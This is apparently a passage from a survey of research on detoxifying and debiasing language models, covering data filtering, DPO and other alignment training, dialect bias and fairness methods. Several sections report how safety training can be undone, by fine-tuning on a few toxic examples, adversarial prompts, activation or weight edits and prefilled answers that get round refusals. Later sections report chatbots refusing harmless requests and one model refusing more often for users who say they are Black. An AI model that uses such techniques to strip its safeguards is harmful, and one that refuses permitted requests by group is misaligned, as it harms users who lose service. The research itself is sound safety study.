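The simplest approach is to remove toxic documents before training. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, distinguish three kinds of filter. Filters based on web addresses catch pornographic sites but little other toxic text. Word lists delete pages that discuss a slur along with pages that use it as an insult. They also miss hateful pages that contain no listed word, as *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) notes. Classifiers score the text as a whole, but developers have often relied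 on closed commercial ones that outsiders cannot check.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested the effect of filtering training data with a classifier. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, a cleaned collection of web text, and trained the same architecture from scratch on versions of C4 without the documents that Perspective scored above a toxicity threshold. They used the standard objective of predicting the next token, then measured each model's toxicity probability with the usual 25 continuations per prompt.

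| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | After toxic prompts | After non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 87% | 44% |
| Score above 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% |
| Score above 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% |
| Score above 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% |

Only 0.6% of C4 scores 0.5 or more, so nearly everything the strictest filter removed was harmless by the usual standard. The resulting model predicted web text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Human raters confirmed that filtering reduced toxicity and saw little change in grammar or coherence. But after strong detoxification, they judged most texts with high Perspective scores to be harmless, so lowering the scores further might not have made the output less toxic.

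Filtering the output worked better in the same study. Welbl and colleagues had the unfiltered model write up to four continuations and kept the first that a separate classifier passed. This lowered toxicity probability to 31% after toxic prompts and 5% after non-toxic ones, without retraining the language model.

Filtering the training data also makes a model worse at recognising toxicity, as Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) found in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* with models of 1.5 billion parameters. Their strictest filter removed 39% of the text in C4 and lowered performance on question answering by 2.7% on average. They acknowledge that having less data may explain part of the loss. However, removing the 8% of C4 with the lowest toxicity scores improved question answering by 1.7%, so quantity is not the whole explanation. Books may be part of the explanation, since they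 were the most toxic domain in the Pile, another large training collection, and also scored well for writing quality.

### Clean text and labelled text

Another option, which takes less compute, is to continue pretraining a finished model on non-toxic text. This is called domain-adaptive pretraining. Gehman and colleagues did this to GPT-2 with about 150,000 web documents. Training on clean text makes polite continuations more likely, but it gives the model no examples of what to avoid. In the 2021 comparison by Liu and colleagues, domain-adaptive pretraining reduced toxicity much less than DExperts did.

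In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) kept toxic text in the training corpus and labelled it. They split the corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens, scored each for toxicity with Perspective, and put a label in front of most samples that scored at least 0.5 or below 0.1. The label is a number in their MEDA strategy, such as "toxicity: 0.1", and a sentence in INST, such as "This is a non-toxic post." Under INST, about 65% of samples received no label, so the model also learned from ordinary text. To generate text, the user puts the non-toxic label in front of the prompt, much as a CTRL user chooses a control code.

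Prabhumoye and colleagues trained models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters. On average, INST cut toxicity probability by 61%, to 0.14. Filtering, which replaced the 4% of samples with a toxicity score of 0.5 or more with non-toxic ones, cut it by only 17%. Neither approach lowered average accuracy on five standard language tasks. INST also improved the detection of social bias by 1.3%, so it avoided the loss of recognition that filtering can cause.

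Most of INST's benefit depends on the label in the prompt. Without it, the reduction in toxicity was 54 percentage points smaller, and less than filtering achieved. Because training also included a toxic label, a user could presumably put that label in the prompt to get toxic text instead.

The result also varies between tests. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared INST with ordinary pretraining, scoring toxicity from 0 to 100. INST lowered toxicity from 41.4 to 19.0 on ToxiGen prompts, but only from 31.2 to 30.1 on RealToxicityPrompts.

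Labels can reduce toxicity without mentioning it. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) labelled each training document with its source. Putting "en.wikipedia.org" in front of the prompt made even a standard model's output less toxic, and the effect was larger in a model trained with these labels.

### Training on rewards and preferences

Quark, which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022, combines the labels that pretraining methods attach to human-written text with reward-based training's scoring of the model's own output. The model writes continuations, a toxicity classifier scores them, and a program sorts them into bands by toxicity, each with its own special token. The model then trains on each continuation with its band's token in front, under a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the next round, it generates text from the token for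 the least toxic band.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people who compare pairs of responses. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training adjusts the language model to maximise:

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ original model)

The KL divergence again limits how far the predictions can move, and β sets the strength of that limit. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs directly. For each prompt it takes a preferred continuation y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, and minimises:

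loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻))])

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the original model, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose β is 1, and training doubles the probability of the polite continuation and halves that of the toxic one. The term in square brackets becomes log 4, σ gives 0.8, and the loss falls to about 0.22.

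The preferences can come from people or from a text classifier. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), they come from a probe, a simple classifier that estimates toxicity from a model's activations.

### What DPO changed inside GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined GPT-2 Medium before and after DPO to see whether training had removed its toxicity. They first trained a probe on 561,808 Jigsaw comments to tell toxic from non-toxic text using the last layer's activations, averaged over each comment. The probe was 94% accurate, and they took its weights as a toxic direction in the model's activations.

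They then looked for the parts of the network that write in this direction. Besides attention heads, each layer of GPT-2 Medium has 4,096 neurons. A neuron compares the current activation x with its input vector k and adds its output vector v, scaled by the result:

sum of neuron outputs = Σᵢ g(x · kᵢ) × vᵢ

The function g is large when x and k match well and close to zero otherwise. Lee and colleagues call k and v keys and values, but these are not the attention keys and values that PPLM shifts. They selected the 128 neurons whose output vectors were most similar to the toxic direction. Multiplying an output vector by the token embeddings shows which words it promotes. For one of these neurons, the list began "delusional, hypocritical, arrogant, nonsense".

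Lee and colleagues tested whether these directions affect the output by subtracting them from the last layer's activations while GPT-2 continued the 1,199 challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Subtracting the probe's direction lowered average toxicity from 0.453 to 0.245, and subtracting a single neuron's output vector lowered it to 0.305.

The DPO training set had 24,576 pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, the preferred continuation was GPT-2's ordinary output, and the rejected one came from PPLM, set to increase toxicity. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs. It lowered toxicity to 0.208 and raised perplexity from 21.7 to 23.3.

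The weights had hardly changed, and every set of parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. The toxic output vectors were still there, but the toxic neurons had become less active because many tiny changes in earlier layers had added up to an offset that moved the activations away from those neurons' input vectors.

The changes to the earlier neurons' output vectors mostly pointed the opposite way from this offset. Lee and colleagues trace this to the function g, which in GPT-2 gives an inactive neuron a slightly negative value instead of zero. Multiplying a change by a negative number reverses it, so thousands of inactive neurons each contributed a small amount in the direction of the offset. Lee and colleagues suspect the KL limit encourages this kind of solution, because it discourages large changes.

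Finally, they multiplied the input vectors of just seven toxic neurons by ten, making those neurons respond more strongly. Toxicity rose to 0.458, about its level before DPO, while perplexity stayed at 23.3. The edit shows that the trained model could still produce toxic text. It is weaker evidence about how DPO suppressed that text, because the same edit might also make the original GPT-2 more toxic.

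### How well the change lasts

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, dispute the importance of the toxic neurons. They took copies of GPT-2 Medium and three newer models that had not been trained with DPO, and set the activations of 256 toxic neurons to their average values after DPO. This reproduced 24% of DPO's drop in toxicity in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral-7B and only about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. It should have reproduced most of the drop if lower activations in the toxic neurons explained it.

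The rest of the reduction in toxicity came from small shifts across all the neurons. Slightly more than half of these shifts moved the activations away from the toxic direction, and the others moved them towards it. When Yang and colleagues copied only the shifts away from it, toxicity fell about as far as with DPO, and further in two of the four models. They therefore disagree with Lee and colleagues about where DPO changes the model, but both groups agree that the model can still produce toxic text and that DPO only thinly covers this ability.

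If so, a little further training should bring it back. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* and proposed an alternative called REPO, which uses the same kind of pairs as DPO. REPO trains a small classifier to predict, from the last layer's activation at each token, whether the token comes from the toxic continuation, while training the language model to make the classifier fail. A KL penalty keeps the model's predictions on non-toxic text close to the original model's.

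They then attacked the detoxified models in several ways. These are average toxicity scores for GPT-2 Medium on RealToxicityPrompts, where the original model scored 0.513:

| Condition | DPO | REPO |
|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 0.224 | 0.206 |
| Further training on 10 toxic examples | 0.357 | 0.294 |
| Optimised adversarial prompt | 0.660 | 0.208 |
| Cancelling the average shift in activations | 0.315 | 0.308 |

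Ten examples undid 46% of DPO's improvement and 29% of REPO's. The adversarial prompt made the DPO model more toxic than the original model but barely affected the REPO model. Against the last attack, REPO did hardly better than DPO, so it had not fully erased the toxicity either. Both methods were more robust on Gemma-2B, where ten examples raised toxicity from 0.244 to 0.304 with DPO and from 0.215 to 0.257 with REPO.

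The problem also affects multilingual models. Dan and colleagues describe experiments in which training on a small toxic dataset in one language weakened a model's safety in others. Even harmless training to teach a model a new language could make it refuse fewer dangerous requests.

Besides hiding a harmful capability, alignment training may make it easier to remove. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) covers harmful responses in general. When the researchers got around refusals by supplying the opening words of the model's answer, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.66 for harmfulness and its aligned version 0.58, so alignment had left most of the capability in place. The researchers then deleted weights linked to harmful responses, allowing general usefulness to fall by no more than 0.05. This removed 47.5% of the harmfulness from the base model and 92.2%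 from the aligned one. Alignment training seems to have concentrated the capability in weights that are easier to remove.

All these studies used fairly small models. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compares six preference-training methods in models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and cautions that the internal changes may differ in models with 70 billion or more.

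### The case for toxic pretraining data

If later training rarely removes a model's knowledge of toxicity, it might help to make that knowledge easier to isolate. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate overlapping concepts after training. Li and colleagues instead tried to reduce the overlap during pretraining, on the theory that a concept overlaps more with others when it is rare in the training data. In a toy transformer with 12 features and four dimensions, a rare feature's direction overlapped less with the others as that feature's share of the data grew.

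Li and colleagues then trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4 plus posts from the forum 4chan. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in five-point steps, training each version twice. Afterwards they either applied steering vectors to 30 attention heads or trained the models with DPO on general preference data. The toxicity scores below are from Perspective, on a scale of 0 to 100. A lower loss means the model predicts ordinary web text better.

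| Pretraining data and treatment | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only, untreated | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan, untreated | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| C4 only, DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan, DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |
| C4 only, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| C4 only, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
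| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |

Adding toxic data made the untreated model worse but mostly improved the treated ones. The most striking result was with DPO, where toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts fell by more than half at almost the same loss. Supervised training on instructions benefited much less. With steering, toxicity was lowest at a 10% share of toxic data and rose again above that.

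The advantage is less consistent under heavier steering. In the last two rows, where the losses are similar, the model trained only on C4 scores slightly better on RealToxicityPrompts. The model trained with 4chan data still does much better on ToxiGen, but Perspective often misses the implied insults that ToxiGen prompts tend to elicit. Li and colleagues also tested the strongly steered models with adversarial attacks on 200 prompts. The attacks succeeded on 46% of them for the C4 model and 38.5% for the model with 4chan data, a difference of 15 prompts that could be due to chance.

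These results do not show that developers should stop filtering. C4 had already been through a word filter, and Li and colleagues added more toxic text than a typical web corpus contains. (About 4% of samples in the corpus of Prabhumoye and colleagues were toxic.) A mild filter that replaced the text it removed did not measurably reduce performance on standard tasks in that earlier study. The strict filters that Welbl and colleagues tested are harder to defend, because they discarded so much harmless text.

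The choice also depends on what happens to the model after pretraining. A company that controls all later training and use might benefit from a model that represents toxicity clearly. Anyone who publishes the weights of a base model has more reason to filter, because users may skip the detoxification or undo it. Li and colleagues did not report whether their treated models resist further training on toxic examples, an attack that undid nearly half of DPO's improvement in GPT-2 Medium.

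## What detoxification costs minority speakers and subjects

Nearly every detoxification method depends at some point on comments that people have labelled toxic or harmless. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) describes two faults in those labels. Many toxic comments attack minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" are unusually common in the toxic examples. Crowdworkers who don't know African American English (AAE) also mistake some harmless AAE for rudeness.

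A classifier can therefore mistake harmless AAE or a harmless mention of a group for toxicity. Researchers call such misleading patterns in training data spurious correlations. A model steered by the classifier will then avoid the dialect and identity words as well as insults. Training a model further on "non-toxic" comments has a similar effect, because some harmless AAE and identity mentions were mislabeled as toxic and left out of that set.

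### The 2021 test on paired tweets

Xu and colleagues detoxified GPT-2 Medium, a base model from 2019, in four ways. They trained it further on non-toxic comments (domain-adaptive pretraining), shifted its activations with PPLM, reweighted its next-token probabilities with GeDi, and filtered its output by generating ten continuations and keeping the least toxic. All four methods used comments from Jigsaw's data, excluding those that annotators disagreed on most.

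They then measured how well the models predicted existing tweets. Some came in pairs with the same message in AAE and in white-aligned English (WAE), the variety associated with white Americans. Others were non-toxic tweets that mentioned a minority identity. These are the perplexities:

| Tweets | GPT-2 | Further training | PPLM | GeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, WAE | 70 | 222 | 160 | 202 |
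| Non-toxic, WAE | 62 | 156 | 133 | 95 |
| Non-toxic, AAE | 193 | 540 | 425 | 328 |
| Non-toxic, identity mentions | 129 | 425 | 555 | 384 |

The table omits filtering, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The rise in perplexity in the first row is intended, since a detoxified model should assign toxic text a low probability. The increases in the other rows are unwanted, and they were largest for tweets with identity mentions. PPLM multiplied the perplexity of these tweets by 4.3, compared with 2.1 for non-toxic WAE.

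Detoxification widened the gap between AAE and WAE much less at these settings. GPT-2's perplexity was already 3.1 times as high on AAE as on WAE before detoxification, and the three methods raised the ratio only to between 3.2 and 3.5. Part of the rise in perplexity on all the tweets probably came from the change of source, because the methods were trained on news-site comments.

In a separate test, Xu and colleagues strengthened GeDi step by step by raising the exponent ω, which magnifies small differences between words' scores. The ratio rose from 3.1 without GeDi to 3.9, 11.1, 25.9 and finally 384.5, the figure that made the study well known. If a standard word scores 0.9 and its AAE equivalent 0.5, GeDi favours the standard word by a factor of 1.8 when ω is 1 and by a factor of about 19 when ω is 5.

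Xu and colleagues used an exponent of 0.3 for the comparison in the table because GeDi's usual exponent of 30 made perplexity nearly infinite. The table therefore probably understates GeDi's effect at its usual strength. But a ratio of 384.5 doesn't mean that GeDi's text is hundreds of times worse, because perplexity has no upper limit and a few words to which GeDi gave almost no probability could account for much of the ratio.

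The human evaluation is better evidence of what users would notice. Xu and colleagues used the first halves of 50 AAE and 50 WAE tweets as prompts, and crowdworkers compared each detoxified continuation with one from ordinary GPT-2. Detoxification reduced toxicity but usually lowered quality too, and quality was consistently lower after AAE prompts. The biggest difference was in staying on topic, where crowdworkers preferred GeDi's continuations half as often after AAE prompts as after WAE prompts. GeDi continued one AAE tweet with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

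In that pair, the AAE version also contains a reclaimed slur where the WAE version has "guy". The slur as well as the dialect may therefore have affected the steering, and the study doesn't separate the two effects.

### Lost coverage and false alarms

Welbl and colleagues found a similar pattern in the models they trained on filtered web text. They measured loss, the logarithm of perplexity, on Wikipedia sentences about different groups. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, the unfiltered model did best on sentences about Hispanic Americans (3.46, against 3.68 for European Americans), but filtering raised the loss most for these sentences. Filtering therefore introduced biases that were absent from the original model.

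Filtering widened an existing gap between dialects. The unfiltered model's loss was already higher on AAE tweets (5.53, a perplexity of about 252) than on WAE tweets (4.77, a perplexity of about 118).

Many of the high Perspective scores that remained after strong detoxification were false alarms, partly because of identity words. With the strictest filter, 30.2% of the continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". A developer who kept working to lower the score could end up removing harmless mentions of gay people.

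Welbl and colleagues found the same disagreement when they used tweets as prompts. The automatic figures below are toxicity probabilities, and the human figures are average ratings from 0 to 1.

| Model | Automatic, AAE | Automatic, WAE | Human, AAE | Human, WAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 72% | 59% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Strictest filter | 22% | 14% | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Human raters saw no clear difference between the dialects. They rated only 100 samples for each combination, with standard errors of up to 0.04, and the automatic measure magnifies small differences by counting the worst of 25 attempts. Still, the comparison suggests that some of the apparent toxicity after AAE prompts is classifier error.

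### What a perplexity gap means

A higher perplexity on AAE means the model gives a lower probability to the words an AAE speaker wrote. A tool that uses the model to complete sentences will therefore make suggestions that fit that speaker's writing less well. Xu and colleagues warn that speakers may have to switch to standard English to get good results. They also warn that a system that avoids a group's name can add to the stigma, and give the example of Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which would discuss Christianity but not Islam.

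The gap doesn't prove that the model misunderstands AAE. A chatbot could give an AAE question a low probability and still answer it correctly in standard English. Unusual spelling, which is hard to predict in any dialect, can also account for part of the gap. The change in the gap after detoxification is therefore more informative than the gap's size.

A small gap doesn't prove fairness either, and Welbl and colleagues show why with an output filter. If the filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the loss per token on a text of n tokens can rise by at most:

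−ln(ε) / n

If a faulty filter rejects three quarters of texts about women and no others, the model may write about women up to four times less often. But on a text of 20 tokens, the loss per token rises by at most ln(4) / 20, or about 0.07. Perplexity therefore rises by at most about 7%, so a severe bias could go almost unnoticed in average perplexity.

### Steering only when toxicity is likely

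Labels usually apply to whole comments, so a method trained on them may suppress every word that is common in toxic comments, including ordinary ones such as "bad". Kim and Cho (2023), in *GTA*, therefore switch the steering off most of the time. Their gated toxicity avoidance runs a separate toxicity classifier on the text at each step:

new p(w) ∝ p(w) × s(w)^g

Here s(w) is the steering method's score for token w. The gate g is 1 if the classifier's estimated probability of toxicity is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. When g is 0, the model's own probability is unchanged.

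Kim and Cho tested the gate on a small GPT-2 that wrote reviews, news and tweets expressing a given emotion. Topic accuracy is the percentage of texts that a classifier assigned to the requested topic.

| Method | Topic accuracy | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unsteered | 71.7% | 1.85% | 7.9 |
| PPLM | 65.9% | 0.58% | 30.0 |
| PPLM with gate | 72.7% | 0.62% | 8.7 |
| GeDi | 68.2% | 0.03% | 7.9 |
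| GeDi with gate | 71.1% | 0.03% | 7.9 |
| DExperts | 62.9% | 0.05% | 43.9 |
| DExperts with gate | 71.0% | 0.05% | 7.9 |

The gate restored nearly all the lost quality at almost the same toxicity. It also cut the time DExperts needed for 100 texts from 960 seconds to 210. In a human evaluation with a larger GPT-2, GeDi lowered topic accuracy from 76% to 66%, and the gate brought it back to 76% without increasing toxicity.

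Kim and Cho did not test AAE or identity mentions, however, and their gate is a toxicity classifier. If it misclassifies a dialect as toxic, it will activate steering for the speakers who need it off. Their best threshold was 0.005, so even a low toxicity score turns steering on. The gate should reduce unintended harm to ordinary text, but it does not protect against the spurious correlation.

### Classifiers that ignore spurious cues

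Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation*, try to correct the classifier. They divide the training comments into groups, called environments, that differ in how closely a spurious cue is tied to toxicity. They then train the classifier to minimise its total error plus a penalty, weighted by β, that encourages it to rely on patterns that hold in every environment. An insult should predict toxicity everywhere, while a cue such as bad grammar may predict it on one website but not on another.

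In one test, GPT-3 inserted grammatical mistakes into the toxic comments used for training and the harmless comments used for testing. An ordinary classifier then got only 6% of the test comments right, because it had learned to treat mistakes as toxicity. The strongest penalty raised accuracy to 16%, still far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

The method brought no significant improvement on text that GPT-3 had generated from varied prompts, where nobody knew the spurious cues in advance. It helped on one of two sets of prompts when Zheng and colleagues tuned β on samples from the same source as the test data. A developer who already knows that identity words are the problem could build environments around them, but dialect is harder because it consists of many small features.

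### Counterfactual training

Madhavan, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *CFL*, estimate how much each word contributes to toxicity by replacing it. Take their example, "Gender1 people are stupid", where "Gender1" stands for a group's name and the sentence scores 0.92:

1. Replace "Gender1" with other likely words, such as "many". The average score is 0.88, so the name contributes 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04.
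2. Replace "stupid" with words such as "smart". The average score is 0.05, so "stupid" contributes 0.87.
3. Repeat this for every sentence that contains the word, and average the results.

Simple counting would attribute toxicity to "Muslim" and "Black" because both occur in a toxic sentence, but their averaged scores were at most 0.07 and 0.05, respectively. Madhavan and colleagues then score a sentence by the sum or the maximum of its words' contributions, and train a language model to lower that score.

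The method halved the toxicity probability of OPT, an open base model, after non-toxic prompts, from 23.7% to 12.0%. After toxic prompts, the probability stayed at 96.6%. The trained models also lost less coverage of protected groups than those of Welbl and colleagues, but this may be because the method barely changed the model's behaviour after toxic prompts. A fair test would compare models with equal toxicity.

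The replacements also depend on a toxicity classifier. If the classifier has already learned to penalise the word "Muslim", replacing that word will lower the toxicity score, and the classifier's bias will be counted as a real effect. Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not eliminated the bias.

### Aligned models in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies support parts of the 2021 finding in newer models, though none measures how well a model handles AAE before and after safety training.

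The shortage of AAE starts in the pretraining data. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 open collections and found AAE in as little as 0.007% of documents. Most of the 16 automatic filters it tested were more likely to keep mainstream English than AAE. By the paper's count, C4's list of banned words removed about 37% of the documents that a dialect classifier had marked as AAE, but only about 8% of all documents. These figures are rough, because native speakers found AAE features in fewer than half of the marked texts they checked.

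Reward models, which supply the scores for much alignment training, can add to the problem. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 of them on pairs of replies where the better one was known. Translating the prompts and replies into AAE using fixed rules lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points on average. The models also scored replies in mainstream English higher, even when the prompts were in AAE. Results were mixed on AAE that people had written, and slightly more models scored AAE higher than mainstream English. The artificial translations may therefore explain some of the bias.

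Chatbots can also refuse harmless requests because of their wording. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes this to the same kind of error as in the older classifiers. The study removes the explicitly harmful words from harmful requests used in safety training, leaving harmless wording that the model has learned to associate with refusal. In the model's internal representations, the harmless requests it refused lay closer to this wording than those it accepted. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that refusal rates vary with the group a request targets.

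Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, tested the effects of stated identity and dialect separately. They asked two aligned models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, to complete 2,219 openings of Wikipedia sentences on gender, race, religion and politics. Some requests began with a self-description such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", while others gave the instruction in AAE or Singlish, a Singaporean variety of English. Qwen never refused, but Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse users who said they were Black than users who said they were white.

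Almost 98% of these "refusals" were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, which may show confusion about a sentence fragment rather than caution. Gemma gave 630 evasive replies to the user who claimed to be Black, 116 to the AAE instruction and 95 to a plain instruction in standard English. Haq and Saldías call the low number for AAE a "dialect jailbreak", but the plain instruction drew slightly fewer evasions, so the dialect doesn't seem to have made the model more compliant. The AAE cue was also a single invented sentence ("Yo, I'ma need some help wif this"), and the text to be completed stayed in standard English. The result is reasonable evidence that naming one's race can worsen the service from one aligned model, but it is little evidence of how people who write in AAE throughout a conversation are treated.

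## Making output equal across social groups

Equalising output across groups needs a different objective from detoxification, because lowering a score for every group can leave the groups unequal. Suppose a model portrays women negatively in 30% of its texts and men in 20%. Halving both figures gives 15% and 10%, so the model still portrays women negatively one and a half times as often as men. Lowering both figures to 10% would close the gap, but so would raising the figure for men to 30%. The gap is zero in both cases, so researchers have to decide what they want besides equality.

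### A target share for each group

Elsahar, Dymetman and Khalifa (2021) fine-tuned GPT-2 to write biographies, and only 7.4% of the results were about women. Each biography of a man is acceptable on its own, and a filter that rejected them all would replace one imbalance with another. Their method, distributional control, instead sets a target for the average over many texts, in this case that 50% of the biographies should be about women.

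Many distributions would meet the target. The method aims for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model, which has a simple form:

new P(x) ∝ P(x) × exp(λ × φ(x))

Here φ(x) is 1 if biography x is about a woman and 0 otherwise. To raise the share of biographies about women from 7.4% to 50%, exp(λ) has to be 92.6 / 7.4, or about 12.5. This multiplies the probability of each biography of a woman, relative to any biography of a man, by about 12.5 and leaves the relative probabilities within each group unchanged.

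The formula applies to complete texts, but a language model chooses one token at a time, so Elsahar and colleagues train a model to approximate the new distribution. The share of biographies about women rose to 36.7%, well short of the 50% target. In tests where every text had to have some feature, such as a particular word, ordinary reinforcement learning produced the feature more often than this method, but its text was less varied and often degenerate. The target also doesn't cover how the texts portray women, so a model could reach 50% with demeaning biographies.

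### Searched prompt prefixes

Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation*, leave the model unchanged and search for a string of tokens to put before the prompt. The search starts from a dummy string such as "the the the". It replaces one token at a time with whichever token most improves the objective, and stops when no replacement helps. The final string is usually nonsense to a human reader.

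The objective raises the probability of sample texts with neutral or positive regard (the impression a text gives of a group) and lowers the probability of those with negative regard, for both groups at once. It has no term for the difference in regard between the groups. Sheng and colleagues expected this difference to shrink as negative text became rarer for both groups, and with small GPT-2 it did for every pair of groups they tested. The same search can also find prefixes that make a model write hostile text about a chosen group.

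They also tried prefixes on DialoGPT, a chatbot of the time. Asked what Shanice was known for, it answered "Fighting people?", while Molly was "a great writer and comedian". With a prefix, Shanice became a professor at MIT and Molly a former administrator at a small consulting firm. (They picked the first pair of replies by hand.)

A prefix can also equalise regard by changing the topic. The prefixes that Yang, Yi and colleagues found in their own search made GPT-2 write text like a clinical report. It wrote, for example, that one man "was described as having a mean plasma level of 0.5%". The search took several hours, and the prefixes did not work well on other prompts.

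### Projecting group information out

Liang, Wu and colleagues try to remove the group from the vector that the model uses to predict the next word. They train a linear classifier to predict gender from this vector, then delete the part of the vector that the classifier relies on. If w is the classifier's direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the vector, the deletion is:

new h = h − (w · h) × w

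If w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), then w · h is 2, and the new vector is (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). Its dot product with w is 0, so this classifier can no longer use it to predict gender. Other directions may still reveal gender, so the procedure trains a new classifier on what is left and repeats the deletion. For the prompt "The woman performing surgery is a", this is meant to remove "woman" from the vector but keep "surgery", so that "doctor" stays likely.

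Full projection damages the text, so Liang and colleagues blend the projected probabilities with the original ones. They give the projected probabilities more weight when many of the likely next words are sensitive, meaning that their embeddings lie far along the direction that separates pairs such as "he" and "she". The sensitive words they found include "captain" and "president" for men and "socialite" and "midwife" for women.

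On GPT-2, the method cut the gap in negative regard between men and women from 0.160 to 0.003 for prompts about respect, and from 0.084 to 0.034 for prompts about occupations. For text about religious groups, human readers' average fairness rating for single sentences rose only slightly, from 3.93 to 4.00 out of 5, but the difference between matched sentences about different groups fell from 0.74 to 0.59. This would be expected if the bias appears mostly when such sentences are compared.

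The weak point is the classifier. When trained on simple templates, it was right 91.4% of the time on templates but only 53.6% on sentences from real sources. Adding both real sentences and sentence fragments to its training raised the second figure only to 63.7%. Projection can't remove information that the classifier fails to find. An accurate classifier also has a drawback, because its direction carries information about the context as well. Studies also differ on how well the text reads. Readers in the original study rated its clarity 4.93 out of 5, but readers in the later test by Yang and colleagues, which used other prompts, rated its fluency 1.95. One output in that test described a woman as "highly experienced highly skilled experienced highly experienced".

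### Debiasing experts

DExperts steers a model by adding the difference between an expert's logits and an anti-expert's to the model's own. *Towards Resource Efficient and Interpretable Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Tong, Zemour and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formula with an expert trained on reversed stereotypes and an anti-expert trained on stereotypes. After "The woman worked as a", this raises the probability of "doctor" and lowers that of "nurse". Training each small model took around five minutes and needed only a few hundred to about a thousand sentences from Reddit.

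These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B before and after steering. The stereotype score is the percentage of test sentences for which the model prefers a stereotypical ending to an anti-stereotypical one, so 50 is ideal. The Hellinger distance, multiplied by 100 here, measures how much next-word probabilities differ between groups.

| Bias | Regard gap | Stereotype score | Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|---|
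| Gender | 1.56 → 1.07 | 67.3 → 62.4 | 19.4 → 25.8 |
| Race | 1.57 → 0.84 | 63.9 → 51.4 | 10.0 → 28.3 |
| Religion | 6.38 → 3.15 | 62.8 → 56.1 | 10.1 → 23.6 |

For all three kinds of bias, the model became fairer on the first two measures and less fair on the third. Tong and colleagues suggest that the Hellinger distance reflects the average case, while the stereotype score depends mostly on the worst words. Another possible reason is that the experts strongly affect a few words for one group without a matching effect for the other. Each figure comes from a single run, but the pattern is too regular to ignore. A study that reported only one of these measures could have found the model either fairer or less fair, depending on which it chose.

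The training sentences are also a problem. The opposite of a stereotype is easy to write when there are two groups and two attributes, but with three of each, a group has two possible opposites and somebody has to choose between them. Some of the reversed sentences are hardly an improvement, such as "the programming lady is probably cute and really nice". Tong and colleagues also replaced the expert with a pretrained model without fine-tuning it, so no opposites were needed. But for race, Llama then chose a meaningful ending over an unrelated one only 74% of the time, down from 92%.

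### UDDIA: one objective for bias and toxicity

Yang and colleagues wanted a single objective that would cover both problems. Their method, UDDIA, minimises the mutual information between the text x and an attribute a, which measures how much the text reveals about the attribute:

I(x; a) = Σₐ p(a) × KL(p(x | a) ‖ p(x))

If text associated with men and text associated with women have the same word probabilities, every KL term is zero and the text reveals nothing. For an attribute with two values, where p(a = 0) is α, they prove a lemma: minimising their loss is equivalent to minimising

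α × KL(p(x | a = 0) ‖ p_θ(x)) + (1 − α) × KL(p(x | a = 1) ‖ p_θ(x))

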